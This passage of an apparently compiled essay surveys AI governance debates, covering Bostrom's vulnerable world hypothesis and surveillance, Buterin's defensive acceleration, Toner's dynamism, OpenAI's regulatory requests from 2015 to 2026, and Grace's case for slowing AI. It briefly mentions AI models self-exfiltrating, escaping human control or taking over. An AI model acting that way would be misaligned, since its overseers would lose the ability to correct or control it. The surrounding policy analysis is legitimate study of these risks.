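Surveillance inside each country would not stop states from attacking one another, and one country that refused to watch its citizens could endanger everybody. Bostrom wrote that even a well-run state that refused on constitutional privacy grounds would resemble a failed state that sheltered terrorists. Only an authority above states could make such a state comply. Under the hypothesis, that authority could be either a legitimate world government or a single dominant superpower.

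Bostrom argued against waiting for a black ball to appear before building a surveillance system. The superpowers had agreed for decades that nuclear war was a terrible danger, yet they never got rid of the weapons. A surveillance system would also take years to build, and a newly published biological method might leave only days or hours to respond. One compromise was to build the system and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admitted that this amounted to "turnkey totalitarianism", and quoted a warning by Julian Sanchez of the libertarian Cato Institute that such a system would be hard to dismantle.

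### Bostrom's reservations and the four arguments

Bostrom claimed only that it would be unreasonable to be confident the hypothesis was false. He wrote that it gave a reason for stronger policing and global governance, though other reasons might outweigh it, and he said almost nothing about the drawbacks of these measures because he thought they were well known. He did not say that the world should build the Panopticon, and he suggested starting with narrower steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of biological equipment.

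Bostrom dealt most fully with the enforcement argument. He agreed that some people get around ordinary bans, and cited the American government's failure to suppress strong encryption. Hughes had concluded from such failures that the state could not enforce its bans, but Bostrom concluded that it would need far greater powers if a single violation could kill millions, which copying PGP could not do. He said much less about how rival states would come to accept a common authority, so the enforcement argument still stands at the international level.

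He only partly answers the knowledge argument. He wanted officials to suppress a few acts that nearly everyone condemns, which is a much smaller task than planning an economy. But they would still have to recognise preparations for an attack with a technology they had never seen. Global governance also offers little protection against the unlucky physics experiment, because a world government could approve it by mistake.

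Bostrom mentioned the capture argument but did not answer it. He warned that if a special interest or a pernicious ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". Competition between countries at least lets people see when another system works better.

The argument for concentrating power depends on comparing two risks. Let p be the probability that the urn holds a black ball, s the chance that surveillance and global governance would stop it, and t the added chance that they would end in lasting tyranny. If the two disasters are equally bad, the system is worth building only when p × s exceeds t. Bostrom argued that p is not negligible, and he hoped to lower t by designing a system that could operate only with the permission of several independent groups. He gave no estimate of s or t. His definition of devastation also includes disasters from which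 humanity could recover, whereas a world tyranny might be permanent. In that case, p × s would have to exceed t by a wide margin.

### The Foresight Institute's reply

Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann wrote *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* in about 2017, so they were replying to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and not to his later urn argument. Peterson had co-founded the Foresight Institute, which published voluntary guidelines for nanotechnology in 2000. Miller, a computer scientist at Google, had presented a paper called "Computer Security as the Future of Law" at an Extropian conference in 1997. Duettmann had studied the ethics of AI.

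Peterson and colleagues argued that civilisation is already a superintelligence, far more capable than any individual. It has no single goal, but people mostly enter exchanges that they expect to benefit them, so it tends to move in directions that help some people without harming others. This is very close to More's spontaneous order. They feared that an AI with one carefully chosen goal would be a "Benevolent Dictator" at best. They followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought people should ask whether there had to be a single ruler instead of who ought to rule.

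They wanted many AIs with different owners and purposes to check one another, as the branches of government do under the American Constitution. In their view, its framers had tried to avoid tyranny rather than build an ideal state. They were willing to accept gridlock, whereas Bostrom and colleagues wanted speed. Yet they agreed with Bostrom that a fast takeoff was more likely than a slow one. They reasoned that people able to give the first AI the right goal would also be able to stop it from taking over. That may be true if the developer is careful, but it gives no protection if the developer is careless.

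Peterson and colleagues conceded that preventing biological attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state does. They preferred a network of automated monitors that would reveal to people only information that met criteria agreed in advance. Their precedent was ThinThread, an NSA program that encrypted data about individuals until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

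For nanotechnology, they proposed a network of defensive machines that would watch one another and hold "an effective monopoly of force". This is close to the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state, so the proposal was more a redesign of government than a way to do without it. They also admitted that the same designs might tempt one country to strike before the others were ready, and wrote, "We see no simple answer to this challenge."

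The whole plan depended on secure computers, which the market was not supplying. Peterson and colleagues thought companies were very unlikely to adopt a security mechanism widely if it cost even 3% more. They had more hope for blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain together, because thieves quickly expose any weakness. But in 2016 a hacker took $60 million from a fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum's users overruled the software, much as a court might, by adopting a new version of the blockchain in which the theft had not happened. Peterson and colleagues called this a "terrible precedent".

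### Buterin's defensive acceleration

The first notable reply to the urn itself came from Hanson (2018), a member of the old Extropian circle, who responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. He doubted that technology was making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned of the costs of relying too heavily on governance.

Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, offered a more practical alternative in November 2023 in his 10,000-word essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology had mostly improved people's lives but thought AI might be an exception. Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication, quoted his complaint that people on both sides had plans to give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope for the best.

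He called his alternative "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though he said the "d" could also stand for decentralised or differential. Developers would speed up technologies such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, which help people protect themselves without a central authority. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in effective altruism, interviewed him and promoted a programme for people who wanted to found d/acc companies. Like the "selective support" that Yudkowsky recommended in 2001, the approach needs no majority in a legislature.

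Bostrom had also recommended better air filters and outbreak monitoring, and he originated the principle of favouring protective technology. He and Buterin disagreed about whether defence would be enough. Buterin pointed to smog, acid rain and the ozone hole as problems that later technology had solved. But those problems allowed years for a response, and a superintelligent AI might not. The ozone hole is also an awkward example for a decentralist because, although industry found substitutes for the harmful chemicals, governments phased them out through a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, which Bostrom cites as a success of global cooperation.

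Buterin's later proposals were less decentralised. In January 2025 he suggested that, if legal liability for AI developers proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI machines would stop unless several international bodies kept approving their use. He wanted any shutdown to affect every machine at once, so that no government could exempt its friends. In 2003 Hibbard had proposed chips that depended on official certificates, but under his plan the government could choose which projects to license.

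Buterin has a financial interest in decentralised technology because he owns a large amount of Ethereum's currency. In 2021 he also gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency with a market value of about $665 million. The institute later campaigned for binding limits on AI, so a simple wish to avoid regulation would not explain the gift.

### Toner on dynamism and stasis

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, published "In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI" on her own site in May 2025. The essay, which also appeared as *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025), takes its main idea from *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) by Virginia Postrel, then editor of the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Postrel contrasted dynamism, a world of constant experiment and competition, with stasis, which values control and stability. Toner said that Adam Thierer, a libertarian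 who works on AI policy, had recommended the book, so this is a documented case of 1990s libertarianism influencing someone in AI safety.

Toner thought it was hard to get more stasist than Bostrom's worldwide surveillance, though she was unsure whether he was prescribing it. She saw the same preference for top-down control in much of the AI safety community. Her examples included plans that end with one project winning and the assumption, supported by Bostrom's race model, that fewer leading AI projects would be safer. She also criticised the enthusiasm for licensing in 2023. That August she had helped run two workshops on how licensing might work, and the organisers concluded that it was not feasible, at least then.

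She had already argued against trying to prevent misuse of AI by keeping it in few hands, in an April post on her site *Rising Tide* (2025). She proposed instead using the time before a dangerous ability spreads to prepare for it, an approach she called more realistic and "less authoritarian".

Toner agreed that AI could kill people or take power from them, and she counted both as threats to dynamism. But she objected that a solution which massively concentrates power would also fail. She noticed growing agreement with this inside the community and partly credited Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had circulated a draft essay on the subject from mid-2024. Dafoe had listed totalitarianism as a risk in 2018, but in Toner's experience people had only recently begun to treat it as a reason to distrust centralised solutions.

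When she criticises Bostrom's paper, people often ask her what she would do about a black ball. She answers that if black balls are real, humanity is probably doomed anyway. She thinks many dangerous technologies are dark grey, with risks that depend on how society handles them, and that people who plan only for black balls ignore the harm their plans would do in a world without them. Her argument is a good reason not to assume that p is close to one, but it is a weaker reply to Bostrom, who left p open and argued that strong enough institutions might save even a world with a black ball.

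Toner admitted she did not really have solutions, but she liked measures such as transparency, whistleblower protection, outside audits and openly available models, with some extra caution before developers release the most advanced ones. Companies can adopt some of these voluntarily, but whistleblowers need a law to protect them from being sued or fired.

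## OpenAI's requests to government, 2015–2026

While Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board, its chief executive asked Congress for the kind of licensing that her workshops later found was not feasible. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its leaders' blog posts, testimony and submissions to government, along with many private emails disclosed through a lawsuit, show what they wanted from the state over more than a decade.

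### A regulator and a private Manhattan Project

Sam Altman called for AI regulation in early 2015, when he was president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and had not yet co-founded OpenAI. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked the American government and all other governments to regulate its development. A technology site reported this in March under the headline *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (Dataconomy, 2015).

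Altman wanted regulators to search the world for groups that were training such a system or already getting help from one. Companies would periodically show officials what their systems could do, but could keep their methods secret. Past a certain checkpoint, the law might require developers to work on computers with no network connection, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. He doubted that this would prevent anything except accidents. He also wanted the first superhuman system to have built-in rules against harming humanity, citing one of Asimov's laws, but admitted that nobody knew how to implement them. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2001 that a committee would choose rules like these.

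He wrote that technology was "often over-regulated" and that the American government had "broken all trust with the tech community" over the past couple of years, probably a reference to the 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. He concluded that regulation would need a new agency. To the objection that it would be hard to enforce, he replied that a lone inventor might succeed but a well-funded group was more likely to, and that most investors and large companies do not want to break major laws. He didn't expect "a little bit of regulation" to cancel out American companies' head start.

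Altman had help with the post from people in the AI safety community. He thanked Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy for reading drafts, and gave special thanks to Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. A LessWrong compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, reproduces the exchange. Altman wrote that since AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first, and he suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the project would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". Yudkowsky had treated the futility of bans as a reason to oppose regulation, but Altman still wanted regulation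 and took that futility as a reason to join the race.

The American government owned the original Manhattan Project and would have owned Hibbard's version. Under Altman's version, five people would have made the hard decisions about what was good for the world. He proposed Musk, Bill Gates, two other technology billionaires and himself. In June he advised Musk to hold back a planned public letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way. The letter would then come out with a message about the constraints the world needed for safety.

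The founders feared concentrated power, mainly that of Google, which owned the AI company DeepMind. For the public announcement, Musk drafted a promise to spread AI widely "in the spirit of liberty", and Altman kept the phrase. Altman also told an interviewer that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, just as most people together restrain a "Dr. Evil". Scott Alexander quoted this in an essay that also appears on the Future of Life Institute's site as *Should AI be open*, and objected that the harder problem was getting a superhuman AI to obey anyone, good or evil.

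Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, partly agreed with the critics. He told Musk in January 2016 that the laboratory should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Until then, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes".

### A government project "when: ??"

In July 2017 Musk forwarded a news report about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed and replied with a path in which OpenAI would remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company with its own hardware in 2018, and later become a "Government project (when: ??)". OpenAI (2024) published the reply but blacked out the lines that followed.

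The published emails from that year don't show OpenAI approaching any official, so the government project was only an idea. Still, OpenAI's leaders could picture the state taking over their work, seemingly because they feared theft by a foreign power, not because they admired government.

In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI should offer officials "trusted, unbiased policy advice", because he often heard that they mistrusted advice from companies. He called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool and thought the laboratory should try its best to remain a non-profit in order to keep it. In March 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm, under the non-profit's control, because it needed billions of dollars for computing. The arm's first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. By Brockman's reasoning, this change gave officials more cause to doubt OpenAI's advice.

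### The licensing agency of May 2023

Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large corporations coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them".

Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above "a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licenses. It would set safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities, and independent experts would audit compliance. SecurityWeek reported that the agency would block models able to "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", or copy themselves and escape. Altman also supported an international body, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, as Hibbard had. He thought it could work because few companies made the necessary chips and the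 United States had power over them.

Altman told the senators that they could base the threshold for a license on computing power, but he preferred to base it on what a model could do, according to The Washington Times (2023). He did not propose a number. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him for examples, he was initially reluctant, then mentioned the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and to help create new biological agents. These abilities are more closely related to the actual danger than computing power is. But officials would have to test a model to find out whether it needed a license, and if the license was for training, they would have to predict the model's abilities before it existed.

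Licensing would have applied to OpenAI before most of its competitors, which counts against the idea that Altman was simply protecting his company. But OpenAI might have found the rule easier to meet than a newcomer would. Altman (2023) said in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that the company had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, with help from outside experts. A new competitor would have had to build the staff and procedures for this from nothing. His support for licensing is therefore consistent with both sincere concern and commercial interest.

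A week after the hearing, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* on OpenAI's website. The post proposed exempting small companies and open-source projects below a significant threshold from licenses and audits. It also argued that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Bostrom had seen the same idea as a reason to consider such surveillance, but Altman and his co-founders saw it as a reason to keep building and "get it right". They thanked Toner, among others, for her help.

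### The lobbying in Brussels

OpenAI had already been arguing for lighter rules in Europe. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had sent European officials a paper on the EU's planned AI Act in September 2022. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. A high-risk label would have brought strict legal duties. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not give general-purpose models that label. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for a similar result, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's paper contributed.

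Sam Altman said in London in May 2023 that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's proposed AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave.

This could be consistent with his Senate testimony if he feared superintelligence but not GPT-3. The licensing agency would have dealt mainly with more powerful models in the future, while the European rules could have covered products OpenAI was already selling. Supporting the agency and opposing the European rules also favored OpenAI financially, because it delayed most of the cost.

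### The submission of March 2025

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. Altman had been optimistic about AI under Trump in December 2024, according to Pringle's *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China* (2024). Days before the inauguration, he told Trump in a 25-minute call that the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's term, according to The Japan Times (2025).

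The new administration then asked the public what to include in its AI Action Plan. Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, replied on 13 March. His first policy proposal, headed "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate", concerned how the federal government should deal with AI companies. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

| Lehane's proposal, March 2025 | Altman's position, May 2023 |
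|---|---|
| Companies work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". | A developer above the threshold needs a license. |
| The Commerce Department runs a single "front door" for companies, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute. | A new agency grants licenses and can withdraw them. |
| The government offers test facilities on its own secure premises and coordinates technical standards for national security risks. | Developers have to meet safety standards, and independent experts audit them. |
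| Officials share classified intelligence about threats and check foreign models for back doors. | The United States leads the way to an international body that can set standards for every country. |
| Companies that take part get an easier path to government contracts and protection for the information they share. | He offered no such reward for compliance. |
| Companies that take part get "liability protections", including preemption of state rules on the security of the most advanced models. | Companies like OpenAI "bear a lot of responsibility" for their tools, and Congress needs a new framework for liability. |

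Lehane complained of 781 state AI bills that year and cited California's SB 1047 as an example of what to preempt. California's governor had vetoed that safety bill in 2024, after OpenAI opposed it in a letter. Lehane noted that preemption would require an act of Congress.

There is a good case for one national standard, because a developer cannot easily train a different model for each state. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, had made the same point about different countries at the 2023 hearing. But a national standard normally replaces state rules with a federal one, and Lehane proposed to replace them with a voluntary partnership. A company that joined would be exempt from state safety rules without becoming subject to any binding federal ones.

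Lehane justified this by arguing that state laws would be easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, which would benefit China. Altman had played down this danger in 2015 because American companies were so far ahead, but Lehane cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that the lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

TechTarget reported that Google, like OpenAI, asked the White House to preempt what Google called a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. The two companies had different histories and leaders but faced the same state bills, which suggests that a common interest motivated their requests.

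In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to require government approval in advance, as he said the EU did, Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier he had asked for an agency that could refuse permission to release a model.

### Loans, guarantees and the free market

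Lehane also wanted the state to do a lot for AI companies. He supported government purchases and guarantees, tax credits, loans and a sovereign wealth fund to bring money into AI infrastructure. He suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government prioritize some orders, to get gas turbines and transformers to data centres sooner. He also wanted American diplomats to coordinate global bans on Huawei's chips.

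In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that a government "backstop" or guarantee could make it cheaper to finance the company's chips and data centres (ITPro, *Governments should not pick winners or losers*). After a public outcry, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want" guarantees for its data centres and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025) reported that the company had discussed guarantees for chip factories with officials but had not formally applied.

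Altman ruled out guarantees only for OpenAI's own data centres, whereas Lehane had supported guarantees for AI infrastructure in general. Altman also suggested, according to The Decoder, that the government build and own computing facilities for the public's benefit, which few libertarians would recommend. In June 2023 he had told an audience in India that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea", as Phartiyal (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*.

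### Policy papers and political money in 2026

OpenAI published new policy proposals in April 2026, and Altman said that superintelligence was a big enough change to need a new New Deal. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), some critics called the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, liked the ideas on auditing, incident reporting and government restrictions on certain uses of AI, but hoped OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians" who promoted the same policies.

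He was referring to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, was the fund's biggest donor, and Fortune describes Lehane as a force behind it. The fund campaigned against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had written New York's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety and transparency. OpenAI's support for audits is harder to reconcile with its leaders' help for this campaign than with opposition to a particular audit bill, because in Congress Bores could work on the national rules that OpenAI says it prefers.

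The money was Brockman's own, not the company's. He and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. Brockman told Wired that his political giving served OpenAI's mission. OpenAI disclosed spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, so the sharp increase began while Biden was president.

By summer 2026 the Trump administration was testing new models before their release. Altman said OpenAI had made many changes to one model during talks with officials, though he did not describe them. He thought government testing was good if it was "understandable, fair and quick" (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release in September, was its first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls "critical". Altman called the government's voluntary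 review of Astra a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI joined the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments.

These reviews resemble the voluntary partnership Lehane proposed more than the licensing agency proposed in 2023. But the administration is also a customer and decides which countries may buy American chips, which can make a voluntary review hard to refuse. OpenAI was changing models at officials' request a year after Altman called prior approval disastrous.

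OpenAI also reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in the company. Altman said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies". That week he had written in the Financial Times that citizens and their elected representatives "must make the rules", a line quoted in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A 5% stake would be far from nationalization, but the government would profit from a company it regulates. If the capture argument is right, it would then regulate the company more leniently.

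### Conviction, interest and a new president

OpenAI says its mission has stayed the same while circumstances have changed. In 2024 it said it remained "a mission-driven organization", that it had needed a new structure to pay for computing, and that the United States had to keep its lead in AI. Lehane described the 2025 proposals as a way to ensure that "democratic AI" prevailed over Chinese AI.

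Conviction explains the early requests well. *Superintelligence*, a 2023 article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued that Altman was sincere because OpenAI's principles matched what he had written in 2015. In both years he asked for a new agency and for safeguards beyond a threshold, and in 2015 he had no AI company for those rules to protect.

It explains 2025 less well. When Altman first asked for regulation, he thought superhuman AI was probably decades away. By January 2025 he expected AGI within four years. If he still feared the technology for the reasons he gave in 2015, he should have wanted binding rules more urgently. He may have come to fear it less, or to fear Chinese competition more. Greater fear of Chinese competition is reasonable, since DeepSeek had narrowed the gap, but it is a better argument for quick, simple federal rules than for having no binding ones.

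Commercial interest explains more of the timing. In November 2025 OpenAI expected about $20 billion a year in revenue and planned to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, or almost nine times its revenue. A company in that position loses a lot each month a regulator delays a new model. OpenAI supported rules more readily when they were general or far off than when they were about to bind it. In 2023 licensing was a distant prospect with an uncertain cost, but by 2025 state legislators were writing bills that could soon apply to the company.

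OpenAI lobbied in Brussels in 2022 and opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, before Trump won the election, so the change of president cannot be the main cause of its shift. It probably explains how far the company went. Lehane quoted Trump and Vice President Vance on his first page, and there was little point in asking them for a licensing agency. When the same administration began testing models in 2026, Altman praised the tests. His requests have generally stayed close to what the government in office was likely to grant.

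### The part libertarian ideas played

OpenAI's language was most libertarian in 2025, when libertarian arguments served its interests. Lehane wrote of a "freedom of intelligence" that both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy" could take away. He also asked for federal money, priority orders and trade restrictions. Libertarians would object to much of this, but all of it would suit a company that wanted fewer obligations and more government help.

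The clearest case of acting on principle against self-interest is an email that Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk in September 2017, when he wanted control of the planned for-profit company. They told him that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed partly to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They admitted that they had kept quiet about this because they were thinking of their own financial return. Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they either committed to staying or left. The two men did have a stake in who ran the company, but by objecting they went against their financial interest and risked losing their largest donor.

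Their warning to Musk applied the concentration argument to a private owner instead of a state. The Extropians had held a general form of that argument, and Peter Thiel was among OpenAI's first announced backers, but nothing in the emails traces the idea to either, and a socialist could have given the same warning.

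## The debate over slowing AI, 2022–2023

When Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, the AI safety community had already spent several months arguing about a stronger measure, deliberately slowing AI down. Many of its members had long dismissed the idea. On 22 December 2022, Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, asked them to reconsider in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace (2022) described people who had tried for fifteen years to design a perfectly good superhuman AI, had given up, and still thought it delusional to ask others to stop building dangerous ones.

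ChatGPT had come out three weeks earlier, but Grace had been having this argument for many months and thought people were coming round to her view. She was partly answering Scott Alexander, whose August essay, also released as an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), listed objections to slowing AI. He compared AI safety to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmentalists all went to the same parties.

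### The reasons Grace had heard

| Reason for not slowing AI | Grace's reply | Is it about government? |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries, or reckless companies, would win an arms race. | Whether to race depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone. | Partly |
| The whole world cannot coordinate. | Countries often adopt similar restraints without a treaty, as they did with human cloning. | Partly |
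| It would betray AI researchers, who are friends and allies. | Many of them share the fear, and nobody has a right to endanger the world. | No |
| Everyone would just die a few years later. | Extra years allow more research and give politics and opinion time to change. | No |
| Too few people will ever believe in the danger. | Strangers were easy to talk to about it, and convincing ten leaders of AI laboratories might be enough. | No |
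| Humanity would never build advanced AI at all. | Delays normally end. | No |
| Fast progress now may be safer, for instance because it would be smoother. | This is plausible, but nobody had settled it. | No |
| Some methods cost too much. Safety researchers who avoid AI companies lose experience and influence. | This could go either way, though a careful employee matters little if the company switches on a deadly machine. | No |
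| Advanced AI would protect humanity from other disasters. | She gave no direct reply and had not heard this one recently. | No |
| Regulators do not understand advanced AI. | Slowing something down takes little understanding. | Yes |

Only one of the ten reasons, the complaint about regulators, is mainly an argument about government, and it is the knowledge argument. On a generous count, the arms race and the difficulty of coordination are also political, since they belong to the enforcement argument, but a person of any politics could believe in them. None of the ten is a claim that the state has no right to interfere.

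People who dislike bans will be quicker to believe that bans fail. Grace suspected that opposition to slowing AI also had unspoken motives. Some people hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age, some found the research too fascinating to oppose, and some loved technology and hated to side with the Luddites. The last motive is the closest to the Extropian outlook, but it concerns technology more than the state. Grace also noticed that people tended to treat a rule as worthless unless it would stop every dangerous project. Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly in 2001, arguing that a single success anywhere would defeat a ban.

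### When a race is worth running

Grace examined the arms race most closely. In her first game, a player uses up one unit by building weapons, and a player who alone builds them takes all ten of the other's units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. She then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything. The two players' average results are below, with Alice's first.

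| | Bob builds | Bob holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Alice builds | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| Alice holds back | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Bob builds, Alice should build too, because losing 6 is better than losing 10. If Bob holds back, Alice should too, because 0 is better than −1. So if each expects the other to hold back, both can do so, and neither gains by building instead.

The result depends on the probability of disaster, p. Building alone is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p − 1, or 9 − 20p, which is positive only if p is below 45%. Building when the rival also builds is worth −1 − 10p, which is better than the −10 for holding back while the rival builds only if p is below 90%. With these payoffs, the players are in an ordinary arms race if p is below 45%, should copy each other if p is between 45% and 90%, and should never build if p is above 90%.

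Grace had made up the payoffs, and she pointed out that extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research. If extinction is ten times as bad as losing to a rival, building alone stops being worthwhile when p reaches 9/110, or about 8%. Grace said that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5% to 10%.

Grace also tried a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. She assumed that unaligned AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and that the rival put everything into speed. The cautious side still did best by putting everything into safety, even though this meant giving up any chance of winning. This result depends heavily on the rival using the safety work,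 which a hostile government might not do. Grace herself had limited trust in her models, but she wanted to show that people who took the race for granted had not done the calculations.

### Ignorant regulators

Grace accepted most of the libertarian complaint about regulators. She argued that officials who know little about a field slow it down all the time, usually without meaning to, so their ignorance hardly matters to someone who only wants delay. She listed valuable technologies that had been slowed by concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, gene drives and human cloning. She also wrote that American drug regulators had banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year.

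Libertarians usually cite delays like that one as a reason to distrust regulators, but Grace cited it as evidence against the view that technology is unstoppable. It is good evidence, but it also shows the harm a blunt rule can do. A rule that slowed everything related to AI would slow safety research too.

Much of what she proposed did not need a law. Researchers could refuse to do work they thought might kill everyone, funders could move money to safer projects, and laboratories could agree in advance when they would stop. Journals could certify a discovery without publishing the details, an idea she based on how physicists had kept nuclear research from Germany in the 1940s. A libertarian could support all of these, but she also listed limits on computing power, through regulation or trade, which most libertarians would resist. She only tentatively favoured slowing AI soon, but argued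 more firmly that people should stop rejecting the idea without thinking about it.

### The pause letter

Three months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, publicly called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter asked laboratories to pause voluntarily, in a way that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if this did not happen quickly. It also called for new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It said that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Barlow had made a similar complaint in 1996 about governments that internet users had never elected.

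By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff had written the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Everyone else saw it only when the institute asked them to sign.

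The institute gave two answers to the objection that other countries would catch up. It argued that nobody wins by building an AI that nobody can control, and that six months was too short for a rival to close the gap. The second answer works only for a short pause, but the institute said the reforms it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

Some signatories had a commercial reason to want the leading laboratories to pause. Musk had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, that month, and Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, which competed with OpenAI for customers and investors. But a six-month pause would not have helped a newcomer much, and most of the other prominent signatories were academics. None of the leading laboratories paused.

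### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. On 29 March he published his own demands in TIME. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap as training became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

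A reporter raised the article at a White House briefing. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where it appeared as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one commenter was alarmed that a prominent member of the community was asking for pre-emptive strikes against nuclear powers. The commenter thought it was time to take warnings against "naive utilitarianism" seriously, in which people justify extreme acts to themselves because the stakes seem so high.

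Other critics, some of them libertarians, accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He replied on 30 March that all law ultimately rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail, and that he had merely been honest about the force involved. He said he had learned this honesty from George Orwell and from Robert Heinlein, a science fiction writer popular with libertarians. An anarcho-capitalist would accept his premise and conclude that most laws are wrong, but Yudkowsky concluded that lawful force differs importantly from unlawful force and that this particular law was worth the force needed to uphold it.

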